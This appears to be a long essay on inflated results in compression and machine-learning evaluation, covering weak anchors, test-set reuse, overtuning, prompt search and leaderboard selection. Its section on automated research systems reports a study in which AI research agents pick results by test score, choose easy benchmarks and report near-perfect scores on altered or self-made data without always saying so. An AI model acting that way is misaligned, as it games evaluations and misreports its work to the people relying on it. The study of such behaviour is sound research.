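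Pärnamaa and colleagues used the chain rule for BD-rates to convert published savings to a common anchor. The paper on DCVC, a learned codec from 2021, reported a BD-rate of −26.0%, so DCVC needed 0.74 times as many bits as its anchor. That anchor needed 1.163 times as many bits as the Intel encoder. Multiplying gives

$$0.74 \times 1.163 = 0.861,$$

a saving of 13.9%, about half the published one. For the codebook-based codec, the sign changes. It had a published saving of 5.2%, but its anchor needed 21.3% more bits than the Intel encoder, so it needs about 15.0% more bits than the Intel encoder itself. That comparison also gave the learned codec an intra frame only every 32 frames and its anchor one every 12.

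The conversion is rough, as Pärnamaa and colleagues acknowledge, because the chain rule is exact only if all the BD-rates cover the same range of quality, and these don't. An independent measurement gives some idea of the error. Dividing DCVC's 0.861 by HM's 0.583 suggests DCVC needs about 48% more bits than HM. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Context Mining for Learned Video Compression*, ran both on the same class of videos with an intra period of 32 and measured 56% more.

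Sheng and colleagues complained that many papers claimed to beat HEVC when they had only beaten x265, an encoder designed for speed. They estimated that x265 needs about 80% more bits than HM, with a range of 44% to 109% across the test sets in their tables at an intra period of 32. This roughly agrees with Ladune and Philippe, since a 40% saving for HM means that x265 needs about 67% more bits. Text retrieval and recommender systems have similar weak-baseline problems, but in video compression anyone can look up which encoder is stronger.

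They also objected to intra periods of 10 or 12, which researchers had chosen because errors in learned codecs build up from frame to frame until the next intra frame. With a period of 12, intra frames take up 51% of the bits in a VTM encoding, compared with 29% for a period of 32. A short period thus wastes bits in the conventional encoder and limits the build-up of errors in the learned one. The next table shows the effect on DCVC for HEVC Class B, based on results from Sheng and colleagues. They measured the second row, and the first follows from their figures by the chain rule.

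| DCVC's bits relative to | Intra period 12 | Intra period 32 |
|---|---|---|
| x265, very slow | −29% | −11% |
| HM | +9.5% | +56.0% |

The top left figure is close to the −26.0% that DCVC reported with a similar anchor. That number was correct, but the same codec with the same weights needs 56% more bits than HM in the bottom right cell.

Sheng and colleagues chose a period of 32 for their own codec as well, which reduced its saving over HM on these videos from 15.2% to 5.3%. For the conventional encoders, they found gaps of more than 30% between colour formats and more than 40% between configurations. Their codec needed 25.4% more bits than VTM at equal PSNR, but 21.1% fewer at equal MS-SSIM after they fine-tuned it for that measure.

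Comparisons between two learned codecs can have the same problem. *Neural B-frame Video Compression with Bi-directional Reference Harmonization* (2025) introduced BRHVC, a codec that predicts frames from both earlier and later ones. Its saving over a similar codec, DCVC-B, was 2.0% with an intra period of 8 and 6.2% with 16. Leaving out the intra frames raised the savings to 15.3% and 17.8%. In the same paper, VTM needed 31% fewer bits at equal MS-SSIM when it could also predict from later frames than in its low-delay mode, so naming VTM and its version doesn't fully describe an anchor.

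Comparisons also depend on the range of quality they cover. The codec in *Towards High-Fidelity Learned Video Compression* (2026) is designed to reach the quality of ProRes HQ, a format that film editors use. Four earlier learned codecs covered on average 24% to 38% of the range from ordinary streaming quality up to that level. From 35.7 to 37.8 dB, a narrow part of the range that BRHVC covers, BRHVC needed 34% to 36% fewer bits than the new codec. A BD-rate over that part alone would strongly favour BRHVC, although BRHVC can't reach ProRes HQ quality.

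The right anchor depends on what the reader wants to know. HM shows how much compression the HEVC format allows, but Sheng and colleagues needed 93 seconds to encode a single high-definition frame with it. The Intel encoder is the sensible alternative for video calls, which is why Pärnamaa and colleagues chose it. Their codec, MLVC, saves 45.2% against the Intel encoder on Class B, but by their conversion factors MLVC saves only about 6% against HM. Both figures are useful, but a reader who sees only "45% better than HEVC" may assume the comparison was with HM.

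Authors who choose their own anchor, intra period and quality range can raise their reported gains, just as they can by choosing a tuning constant by its test score. It is hard to tell how often they do this deliberately. Many probably adopted the previous paper's settings, which keeps the papers comparable but also keeps a weak anchor in use.

### Progress under common measurement

Fu and colleagues say their audit "establishes no error in any paper". They inferred the measurement rules from the released numbers, and the codecs' authors have not confirmed these rules. Estimated bits, unrounded pixels and any of the borders are legitimate choices if a paper states them and applies them to every codec in its comparison.

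Differences in measurement also can't account for most of the progress in learned image compression. On Kodak, with the same reference and quality range for every codec, the best learned codec of 2020 needed 2.58% more bits than VTM. The best needed 13.96% fewer bits than VTM by 2023 and 18.95% fewer by 2025. The 2025 codec needs about 21% fewer bits than the 2020 one, while the rules for bits, rounding and borders typically shift a comparison by a few points at most. The rerun supports this for the later years. When both codecs follow the same rules on Kodak, MLIC++, the best codec of 2023, needs 4.85% more bits than HPCM, compared with 6.15% on their released curves. In text retrieval, by contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence of improvement.

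The most recent gains are less certain. No codec from 2026 has a better released curve than HPCM on Kodak or CLIC Pro. Three have better curves on Tecnick, by 1.00% to 2.33%. Fu and colleagues reran two of these three, and only CMIC kept its lead, and that lead depends on the border.

In video, measuring codecs against the same anchor can make progress look larger. The DCVC paper reported a bitrate saving of 26.0%, and the paper on its 2025 descendant, DCVC-RT, reported 43.5%, an apparent gain of 17.5 points. But the DCVC-RT paper used a far stronger anchor, HM. Pärnamaa and colleagues' conversion to the Intel encoder as anchor gives savings of 13.9% for DCVC and 67.0% for DCVC-RT, so DCVC-RT needs about 62% fewer bits than DCVC. Part of that reduction comes from DCVC-RT's ability to work with a single intra frame, which is itself an improvement.

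Fu and colleagues' evidence also has gaps. They could use only codecs with released numbers, so strong methods may be missing. One such method, a version of MLICv2 that keeps optimising while it encodes each picture, would be 0.6% to 2.5% ahead of HPCM if its published savings are comparable. Fu and colleagues reran only eight codecs, and their fixed quality ranges exclude the lowest bit rates. On Tecnick, DCAE needs 0.96% more bits than GLIC within the range but 4.22% fewer just below it.

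They also have their own codec in the ranking. The GitHub account that publishes the audit also publishes ChWDTA, which is third on Kodak and second on Tecnick by its released curves. Fu and colleagues reran only published codecs, and ChWDTA was still a preprint, so it was not part of the rerun in which GLIC lost its lead. Its published saving on CLIC Pro also differed by 0.86 points from the recalculated one. Because the audit's code, data and scoring rules are public, other researchers can run ChWDTA under the same conditions.

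## How much unreported attempts add to a score

Critics of weak baselines and defenders of shared test sets disagree about whether the number of attempts behind a score matters in practice. For the bird filter, keeping the best of 20 useless settings added about 0.75 points, almost the whole reported gain. But when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. In both cases, all the settings were chosen before anyone saw a score. Researchers often look at a result before deciding what to try next, and readers usually see only the attempt that ended up in the table.

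### Fixed lists and adaptive searches

Suppose the bird researchers write down 50 combinations of threshold and padding, then score each one on the same 5,000 recordings. The scores determine which combination they pick but not which ones they try. In an adaptive search, the researchers use each score to choose the next combination. If a threshold happens to suit a few odd recordings, they will probably try similar thresholds next, so luck in one trial can carry over to later ones.

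The fixed list contains 50 models. In an adaptive search of 50 trials, the researchers could end up testing any of $2^{49}$ models (about $6 \times 10^{14}$), even if they learn only whether each trial set a new record. Nobody can say beforehand which of these models the recordings will lead to, so a guarantee has to cover all of them. Bertran and colleagues use a standard bound for this. With $N$ possible models and $n$ test items, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that no model's score is further from its true accuracy than

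$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 5,000 recordings and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is 2.8 points for the fixed list and 6.1 for the adaptive search. It is larger if the researchers see full scores instead of yes-or-no answers, because there are then many more possible models. These are worst cases, and typical errors are smaller.

Repeated selection can also lead to a worse choice, as Cawley and Talbot argued in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). If a validation score is too high by the same amount for every setting (bias), the best setting still wins, but if it is too high for some settings and too low for others (variance), a search will favour the settings whose scores are too high. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reports that in Cawley and Talbot's experiments on artificial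 data, the validation score kept improving while performance on new data got worse. The evidence from real data was thinner, though a more flexible version of one method seemed to overfit the validation data more than a simpler version. According to Bertran and colleagues, the damage could be as large as the differences between learning algorithms, which is enough to change which algorithm looks better.

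### Limiting what a test set reveals

Because adaptive search does harm only through what researchers learn from the test data, one remedy is to tell them less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed such a procedure in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The researchers have free access to a training set, while a program guards the held-out data and answers questions about them:

1. The researchers ask how well a model does.
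2. The program computes the model's score on the training set and on the held-out data.
3. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The researchers learn only that the held-out data agree with it. The program adds a little random noise to the cut-off for "close", so that they can't work out the held-out score from many near misses.
4. If the scores are far apart, the program returns the held-out score with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

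Only questions that reveal overfitting use up the budget, because a model that has learned something real does about equally well on both sets.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, where contestants have no use for a training score. They described it in *The Ladder* (2015):

1. The organisers fix a step size, for example one percentage point, and keep a record of the best score so far.
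2. A contestant submits a model, and the organisers score it on hidden data.
3. If the score beats the record by more than the step, the organisers publish it, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the new record.
4. Otherwise the contestant sees only the old record.

Someone who submits hundreds of slightly altered models therefore learns nothing from the small score changes that an ordinary leaderboard would show. Small real gains stay hidden too. With a step of one point, the bird filter's 80.8% would not have counted as a new record over the plain network's 80.0%.

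### Overtuning in hyperparameter search

Schneider and colleagues measured how often a longer search leads to a worse choice. They call this overtuning. At each point in a search, the incumbent is the setting with the best validation score so far. If $\lambda_t^*$ is the incumbent after $t$ trials and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ is the error of a setting on new data, then

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

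For example, a search starts from a default with a true error of 20%, moves to a setting with 15%, and then moves to one that looks better on the validation data but has a true error of 16%. The overtuning is 1 point. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest true improvement during the search, here 5 points, which gives 0.2. A value above 1 means the search ended on a setting worse than the default.

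Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of hyperparameter searches, all of them random searches or fixed grids. They left out the 38.5% of searches that had improved on the starting setting by less than 0.1 points, because dividing by such a small improvement gives meaningless ratios. Of the remaining searches, about 60% had no overtuning, 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1, and 10% had a relative overtuning above 1. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half of their searches.

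The true error of a setting is unknown, so they estimated it on a separate test set. The formula compares the final setting's estimated error with the lowest of several noisy estimates, which is probably low partly by chance. Some of the overtuning they measured therefore comes from the winner's curse, though less where the test sets were large.

One collection of 14,400 random searches, each with 500 trials, varied the learning method, scoring rule, amount of data and validation method so that the effect of each could be estimated. In a statistical model of the results, the odds of some overtuning more than double over roughly the first 380 trials and then level off. The odds are about half as high with 5,000 rows of data as with 500. The learning method matters more than the number of trials or the amount of data. The odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, are five times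 those for a simple linear method.

Overtuning concerns the quality of the chosen settings, but a researcher who tunes on the test set also reports an inflated score. The same 14,400 searches suggest how inflated it would be. For the linear method with 500 rows, a fifth of them used for validation, the model's estimate of the gap between the winner's validation accuracy and its accuracy on new data is 3.0 points. For CatBoost the gap is 5.1 points. Using 5,000 rows reduces either gap by about 2.6 points, and validating on many different splits reduces it by about 2.8. These estimates are probably slightly low because the researchers retrained each winner on all the data before testing it.

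Adaptive search did not do clearly worse than random search in a comparison by Schneider and colleagues. They tested two programs for Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the earlier scores and uses it to choose the next setting. After 250 trials, the odds of some overtuning were 9% higher with one program and 21% higher with the other than with random search, but the overtuning that occurred was about a quarter smaller. One program also found settings that did slightly better on new data. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the fitted model smooths out some of the noise in the scores. They also cite a 2025 comparison on 64 datasets in which Bayesian optimisation chose slightly better settings than random search but left a larger gap between validation and test scores. If that holds generally, a researcher who uses adaptive search on the test set would get a good method and an especially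 inflated score.

### Prompt search on exam questions

Researchers who work with language models also tune prompts, the instructions and examples that a model receives with each question. Programs can do this automatically by writing prompts, scoring them and revising the best ones. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final score can then be meant to show either how well the winning prompt did on the questions used to select it, or how well a prompt found by running the same search will do on new questions. Papers often report the first, although users care about the second.

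Zhang and colleagues propose a reporting procedure called SIREN:

1. Run the prompt search on its own set of questions. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that it produces.
2. Take a separate pool of questions and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
4. Score every prompt on the second half and take the weighted average of these scores.
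5. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by reweighting the questions at random 2,000 times.

So no question is used both to set the weights and to compute the score in the same split. Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. They used eleven freely downloadable models, two search programs (random search and DSPy, a library for tuning prompts) and four search budgets, which makes 176 combinations across the two subjects. For each combination, they used a reference score calculated from 100,000 random splits of all the results to determine whether tuning had beaten the model's default prompt.

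The simple method of reporting the best prompt's score on the whole pool gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference on average, depending on the subject and the search program. It agreed with the reference about whether tuning had helped in 109 of the 176 cases, while SIREN agreed in 167. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three maths models for which the verdict was wrong with DSPy and a budget of 1.5 million tokens.

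| Model | Default prompt | Best prompt's score | SIREN's estimate | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 | 19.6 | 21.4 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| GLM-4 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 16.6 |

A paper on Yi-1.5 could have reported a gain of 1.8 points from tuning, but the reference shows a loss of 0.3. For GLM-4, the default and the reference differ by less than the rounding, so the verdict means little. SIREN also made mistakes when scores were nearly tied. With the smallest budget, it estimated tuned Qwen2-7B at 25.6%, below the default's 25.7%, although the reference was 25.8%.

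However, these flips don't show that luck inflated the best prompt's score by 1 to 3 points. The reference uses SIREN's own weights, which are almost equal. In the main experiments, a prompt's weight is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its score between 0 and 1, so a prompt that answers 30% of the questions correctly gets only about 10% more weight than one that answers 20%. SIREN's figure is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, which is bound to be lower than the best prompt's score.

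Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing each method with its own target on fresh data. The best prompt's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's by 0.24, and each gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 cases. Someone planning to use the single best prompt would therefore have lost little by trusting its score. In this experiment, the choice of what to report mattered far more than the winner's curse. In their controlled simulations, however, the best score became more inflated as the number of candidates grew.

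### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Readers of these papers can at least find out that a search took place, but some companies made attempts that outsiders could not see on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tracked the anonymous models that appeared there between January and March 2025. It found no private models from academic laboratories, but Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site shared an unreleased model's rating privately with its provider and then removed the model, so a company could release its highest-rated variant.

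The size of the advantage is unclear, because the paper's summary gives 100 points for ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20. Both figures come from simulations, but they can't describe the same one. The team also ran a real test with models from Cohere, where several of them worked. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

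LMArena, which ran the site, disputes most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the simulated advantage depends on a spread of ratings that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own analysis found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that advantage shrinks as new votes come in. It adds that the ratings of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. It also says that any provider may test several variants, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

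LMArena is right that the 17-point difference between the copies is ordinary noise, since each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. But a company that picks the best of many variants benefits from that noise. A margin of 21 points corresponds to a standard error of about 11. If 27 equally good variants each had as many votes as the Cohere copies, the best one's rating would be about two standard errors too high, or 21 points. If the site pools old and new votes, this inflation would halve once the released model had doubled its votes. The result is much closer to LMArena's estimate than to the simulations. It counts only luck, though, while the paper's simulation also included real differences between variants, and picking a better model is not an error. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Cohere's larger model is about twice the expected noise, so it probably reflects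 some real difference.

LMArena first replied in a tweet that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the reply didn't address the paper's point, which is that a company can test several variants and release the one that scores highest. LMArena later promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. The site is now called Arena, and its 2026 policy requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested before release is the one they will release.

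New votes eventually correct a lucky rating on Chatbot Arena, whereas a lucky score on a fixed benchmark, such as Kodak's 24 photographs, stays in the table for as long as people cite the paper.

### Automated research systems

Some programs now carry out whole research projects, from the idea to the finished paper, and can run many more trials than a person. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two such open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose what to report by test score. In both systems, a language model that can see the test scores judges candidate experiments and picks the one to develop or report.

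Luo and colleagues invented a task to make sure that the systems had never seen it. A program has to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. From each of 20 research projects, they took five candidate experiments that were ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version with only the test scores reversed, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. A judge that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions. The table shows how often each system picked each candidate in 200 trials.

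| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

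The AI Scientist v2 never picked the weakest candidate in the original version, but picked it in about half of the trials once it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory shifted less, but its change was still far too large to be due to chance.

The experiment measures a tendency, not how much scores are inflated. On the 10,000 test items used here, choosing the best of five equally good candidates would add at most about half a point. The inflation would be larger with smaller test sets or many more candidates. The reversed scores are an extreme case, because in real experiments the candidate that scores best on test data is seldom the worst on everything else.

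Other choices raised scores more. Luo and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random, so that no honest method could be expected to score above 80% or 70% on the test data. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97% in another. It had used only part of the dataset or made up its own, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the change of data. It chose benchmarks from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time when its instructions listed the best earlier score on each benchmark, compared with 18% when they didn't.

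Reviewers would struggle to notice such selection. Luo and colleagues gave another language model 200 projects, half of which had selected results by test score. Given only the finished papers, it classified 53.5% of the projects correctly, barely better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it classified 70% correctly but still missed a third of the projects with selected results. The two systems date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently, but any system whose judge sees the test scores could select results the same way.

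### Self-improving systems and a fixed benchmark

An AI agent can also use a benchmark to improve itself, by proposing changes to its own prompts or code, testing them and keeping those that score better. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* compares eight rules for deciding which changes to keep, or promote. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and in each round a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest types from map data. Every round of a run used the same 2,000 evaluation items. The researchers checked each promoted change on 50,000 separate items and called the promotion false if the change brought no improvement there. They ran each rule 30 times. The table gives results for five of the rules.

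| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final improvement on new data | Overstatement on the reused items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of the eight if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Keep a small group of top scorers and build on them | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points | 0.47 points |
| Require significance at the 5% level for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
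| Divide the 5% equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

With 10,000 evaluation items instead of 2,000, the simplest rule still made 71 false promotions. Its final system was about as good as any, though, and even the 2,000 reused items overstated the total improvement by only 0.43 points. The number of attempts therefore matters little to someone who only wants a good system at the end of a long search, but it matters a lot to readers of papers, who treat each promotion as a finding.

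Applying an ordinary significance test to each change cut the false promotions from 75 to 4, without any correction for adaptive search. This suggests most of them came from small lucky differences rather than from luck accumulating over many rounds. Some of the 75 may have been real improvements, since a tiny gain can look like a loss on 50,000 items.

REUSE is the rule that the paper introduces. It tells the agent only which change it promoted, if any, and never shows the scores. The agent's later proposals can then depend on the evaluation items only through the record of past promotions, and there is a limited number of possible records. If there have been $p$ promotions before round $t$ and each round tests $K$ changes, REUSE allows each test an error probability of

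$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,K H},$$

where $\alpha$ is the total error allowed, here 5%, and $H$ is the number of possible records with $p$ promotions, which is $\binom{t-1}{p}$ times $K^p$. For example, one promotion in nine rounds of eight changes could have happened in 72 ways. Adding up all the allowances gives at most $\alpha$, so the probability that REUSE makes even one false promotion in a run is at most 5%.

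In the first round the allowance is 0.0016 per change, compared with 0.00003 if the 5% is divided equally among all 1,600 possible tests. This explains why REUSE made good progress while the equal division hardly moved. The allowance then shrinks very quickly, to about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ in round 100 after three promotions, but the improvement needed to pass grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm:

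$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the share of items on which the old and new versions get different results. If $d$ is 10%, a change must raise the score by about 2.7 points in the first round and 6.0 points in round 100 to pass reliably with 2,000 items. A half-point gain would need about 57,000 items to pass reliably in the first round, far more than most benchmarks have. The comparison covers a single prediction task and a small language model, so the counts of false promotions may differ for other tasks and models.

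Bertran and colleagues attribute the fact that long searches usually overfit so little to good strategies being short. This explanation also depends on limited information, because a model can overfit a benchmark only if information about that benchmark gets into it, and a few words can carry only a little. For one language model in their experiments, the original agent had made about 30 unusual design choices. A fresh agent did as well with a 16-token description as with longer ones, but performance collapsed at eight tokens, which left no room for the batch size and two design details. Without any description, a fresh agent got no further than the original agent's first attempt, so the description carried useful information.

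In the next experiment, the agents used a version of the Ladder that returned only "improved" or "not improved" instead of a score. They did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. With at most 50 trials and seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error on 5,000 items is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper calculation for accuracy scores gives a narrower margin. On the five classification datasets, the gaps between validation and unseen data were between 0 and 1.9 points.

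The explanation also predicts that a short description should not be enough to reproduce overfitted gains. In the runs where the researchers had pushed agents to exploit the validation data, fresh agents given a 128-token description failed to match the original at each of the 38 badly overfitted stages, but at only six of the other 64.

The formal guarantee for short descriptions is much weaker than these results. For a 32-token description drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, and 5,000 validation items, it allows an error of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens and only a tiny fraction of those are sensible descriptions. The guarantee also covers only the model that the fresh agent builds, and it assumes that the language model was not trained on the validation data.

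A choice that takes only a few bits to describe can still inflate a score by as much as the small gains many papers claim. The bird researchers' choice among 20 combinations takes less than five bits to write down, yet it can add 0.75 points. Short descriptions can explain why years of tuning did not inflate scores by ten points, but they can't show that a half-point gain in a single paper is real.

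## Whether audio codec gains hold on sounds the authors did not choose

Even authors who try only one setting can raise their reported gain through their choice of test recordings. Most image compression papers test on the Kodak photographs, but audio papers have no such common collection, and some authors pick recordings after checking how the competing codecs handle them. Many audio engineers consider this good practice, and the standard manual for listening tests requires a version of it, though to a critic it resembles test-set tuning.

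### How listeners score a codec

CD audio takes about 1,400 kilobits per second (kbps), and recent neural codecs compress speech to fewer than ten. At such low rates, a codec synthesizes part of the sound it plays back. A voice can sound right even when its waveform differs greatly from the original, so a measure like PSNR, which compares waveforms, is a poor guide to quality, and researchers ask people to listen.

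The usual procedure is MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets it out in ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015):

1. The listener plays the original recording, about ten seconds long, with a label that identifies it as the reference.
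2. The listener also gets a set of unlabelled versions: one from each codec, a second copy of the original (the hidden reference), and two anchors. The anchors are copies without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz and 7 kHz, so they sound muffled.
3. The listener switches freely between all of these and gives each unlabelled version a score from 0 ("bad") to 100 ("excellent").
4. The listener repeats this for every recording in the test.

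In these listening tests, an anchor is a deliberately degraded copy of the recording, not a reference encoder as in image and video compression. The hidden reference is there to catch listeners who guess. ITU rules exclude anyone who scores it below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings, or who scores the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15% of them.

The anchors keep listeners from using the scale very differently, but they also influence the scores. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) used a variant in which listeners rate one codec at a time beside the reference and a single anchor. When the anchor was Opus, a conventional codec, at 6 kbps, the neural codec StableCodec scored below ESC, another neural codec. With Opus at 9 kbps as the anchor, StableCodec scored above ESC, and the better anchor generally lowered codec scores. Scores of 80 in one paper and 75 in another therefore don't show which codec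 is better.

### Different recordings in almost every paper

Coldenhoff, Granqvist and Cernak (2024), in *OpenACE*, listed the speech collections on which researchers had tested eight neural codecs.

| Codec | Speech collection | Open to anyone | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | AudioSet, DAPS | Yes | English |
| SoundStream | VCTK, LibriTTS | Yes | English |
| Lyra | VCTK | Yes | English |
| Zhen and colleagues' codec | TIMIT | No | English |
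| WaveNet codec | WSJ | No | English |
| LPCNet | NTT | No | Various |
| Gârbacea and colleagues' codec | LibriSpeech | Yes | English |
| Kankanahalli's codec | TIMIT | No | English |

They conclude that almost every codec was tested on different data. The table shows slightly more overlap than that, since SoundStream and Lyra share VCTK, and two codecs share TIMIT. But two papers that use the same collection may still pick different recordings from it. Half of the codecs were tested on collections with restricted access, and only LPCNet's test included languages other than English.

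Coldenhoff and colleagues also object that researchers often test a neural codec on recordings similar to its training data. That is unfair to conventional codecs such as Opus or EVS, a codec for mobile phone calls, because nobody fitted those to one collection of recordings.

Their remedy is a fixed benchmark made of seven open collections, with 5.9 hours of sound from 77 speakers in ten languages. It includes test signals from standards bodies, emotional speech and music. It is much broader than an earlier evaluation of LC3, a Bluetooth codec, which used 24 samples of German speech. Still, two English collections supply 1,717 of the benchmark's 2,045 files. English speech therefore carries 84% of the weight in an average over files, and failing on music would barely lower a codec's average score.

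The kind of speech also affects scores. Coldenhoff and colleagues had 36 listeners rate four conventional codecs on emotional recordings at 16 kbps. Averaged over the codecs, sad speech scored 64.3 and angry speech 60.5. That 3.8-point gap is modest for MUSHRA, but larger than the differences many papers claim between two codecs on other scales.

### The case for difficult recordings

*HILCodec* (Ahn, Woo and colleagues, 2024) presents a small neural codec that can work live. Most neural speech codecs reproduced randomly chosen speech so well that the recordings were useless for comparing them. For their speech test, the researchers therefore encoded a pool of candidate recordings with an early version of HILCodec and kept those that came out badly distorted. They explain this in an appendix.

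ITU's manual supports them in principle. It calls for critical material, meaning recordings that stress the codecs in the test, because an experiment without it will fail to reveal differences. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), which covers damage so slight that only experts hear it, is stricter and allows only critical material. It accepts a finding of "no difference" only if the experimenters can show that their test would have detected one. They can do this by including recordings with faults that experts are known to hear and novices are known to miss.

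ITU says that MUSHRA scores should ideally lie between 20 and 80, and that a test may be invalid if most fall between 80 and 100, a rough sign that it was too easy. In HILCodec's second listening test, on speech, noisy speech and music, the codecs at higher bitrates (HILCodec, DAC and EnCodec at 9 kbps and EVS at 16.4 kbps) all scored between 83.7 and 93.2. Ahn and colleagues describe picking hard recordings only for the separate speech test, so easy material may be part of the reason.

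Difficult recordings are less necessary when the codecs being compared sound worse. In the same mixed test at 3 kbps, HILCodec scored 82.9 and its three rivals scored between 60.4 and 64.4, a gap that was clear without seeking out difficult sounds. *Entropy-Guided GRVQ for Ultra-Low Bitrate Neural Speech Codec* (2026) reports a test with eight randomly chosen audiobook clips and eight experienced listeners. The new codec beat Mimi, an established one, by 21 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Randomly chosen clips were enough to show that difference, but they are much less able to separate two codecs that both score above 85.

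### Which way the selection tilts the result

The ITU requires tests to use critical material, which a small group of experts should choose from a larger pool. The search must cover every system in the test, and the test report must describe the search. The ITU does not allow artificial signals designed to break one particular codec.

The listening test in *High Quality Audio Coding with MDCTNet* (2022) comes close to using independently chosen sounds. From 51 items of typical broadcast material, four expert listeners picked ten that were hardest for each of the two codecs while keeping a balance of content. Ratings from eighteen other listeners showed no statistically significant difference between the new codec, MDCTNet, at 24 kbps and Opus at 48 kbps. MDCTNet did best on tonal sounds and Opus on clean speech, so even this careful result depends on the mix, and replacing a few musical items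 with spoken ones could have put Opus ahead.

HILCodec's developers searched with only one codec, their own. To see what that does, write the damage that codec $c$ does to recording $i$ as

$$D_{c,i} = h_i + w_{c,i},$$

where $h_i$ is how hard the recording is for any codec and $w_{c,i}$ is the extra damage from that codec's particular weaknesses. Keeping the recordings with the largest damage under an early HILCodec selects for high $h_i$, which hurts everyone, and for high $w_{c,i}$, which hurts only HILCodec. As long as the final version has kept some of the early version's weaknesses, the test leans against its authors.

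That makes their result more credible. HILCodec at 3 kbps clearly beat AudioDec and EVS, which used about twice as many bits. It came slightly behind HiFi-Codec, which has more than six times as many parameters and can't run in real time. The selection may have contributed to that loss.

The bias can also favour the authors. If developers keep the recordings their early version coded badly and then improve the codec until those recordings sound good, they have removed $w_{c,i}$ on the test items. Searching for test items with a rival's codec would favour the authors from the start. A reader who sees only the final scores can't distinguish these cases, which is why the ITU wants the search documented.

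Biswas and Villemoes (2025) used a different rule to choose test sounds in *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio*. The two Dolby researchers wanted to improve DAC, which is known to struggle with tonal sounds such as a glockenspiel. They trained their version, DACe, on extra tonal recordings, and synthetic tonal sounds filled a third of every training batch. For the listening test, they chose excerpts on which DAC and DACe differed most in Mel loss, which compares the frequencies in the original and decoded sound on a scale that resembles human hearing. Developers train such codecs partly by minimising this loss. The excerpts came from an internal Dolby collection because those in ODAQ, an open collection, were not hard enough. None had been in the training data. DACe did better than DAC in the test, with strong gains on triangles, a glockenspiel and one speech excerpt.

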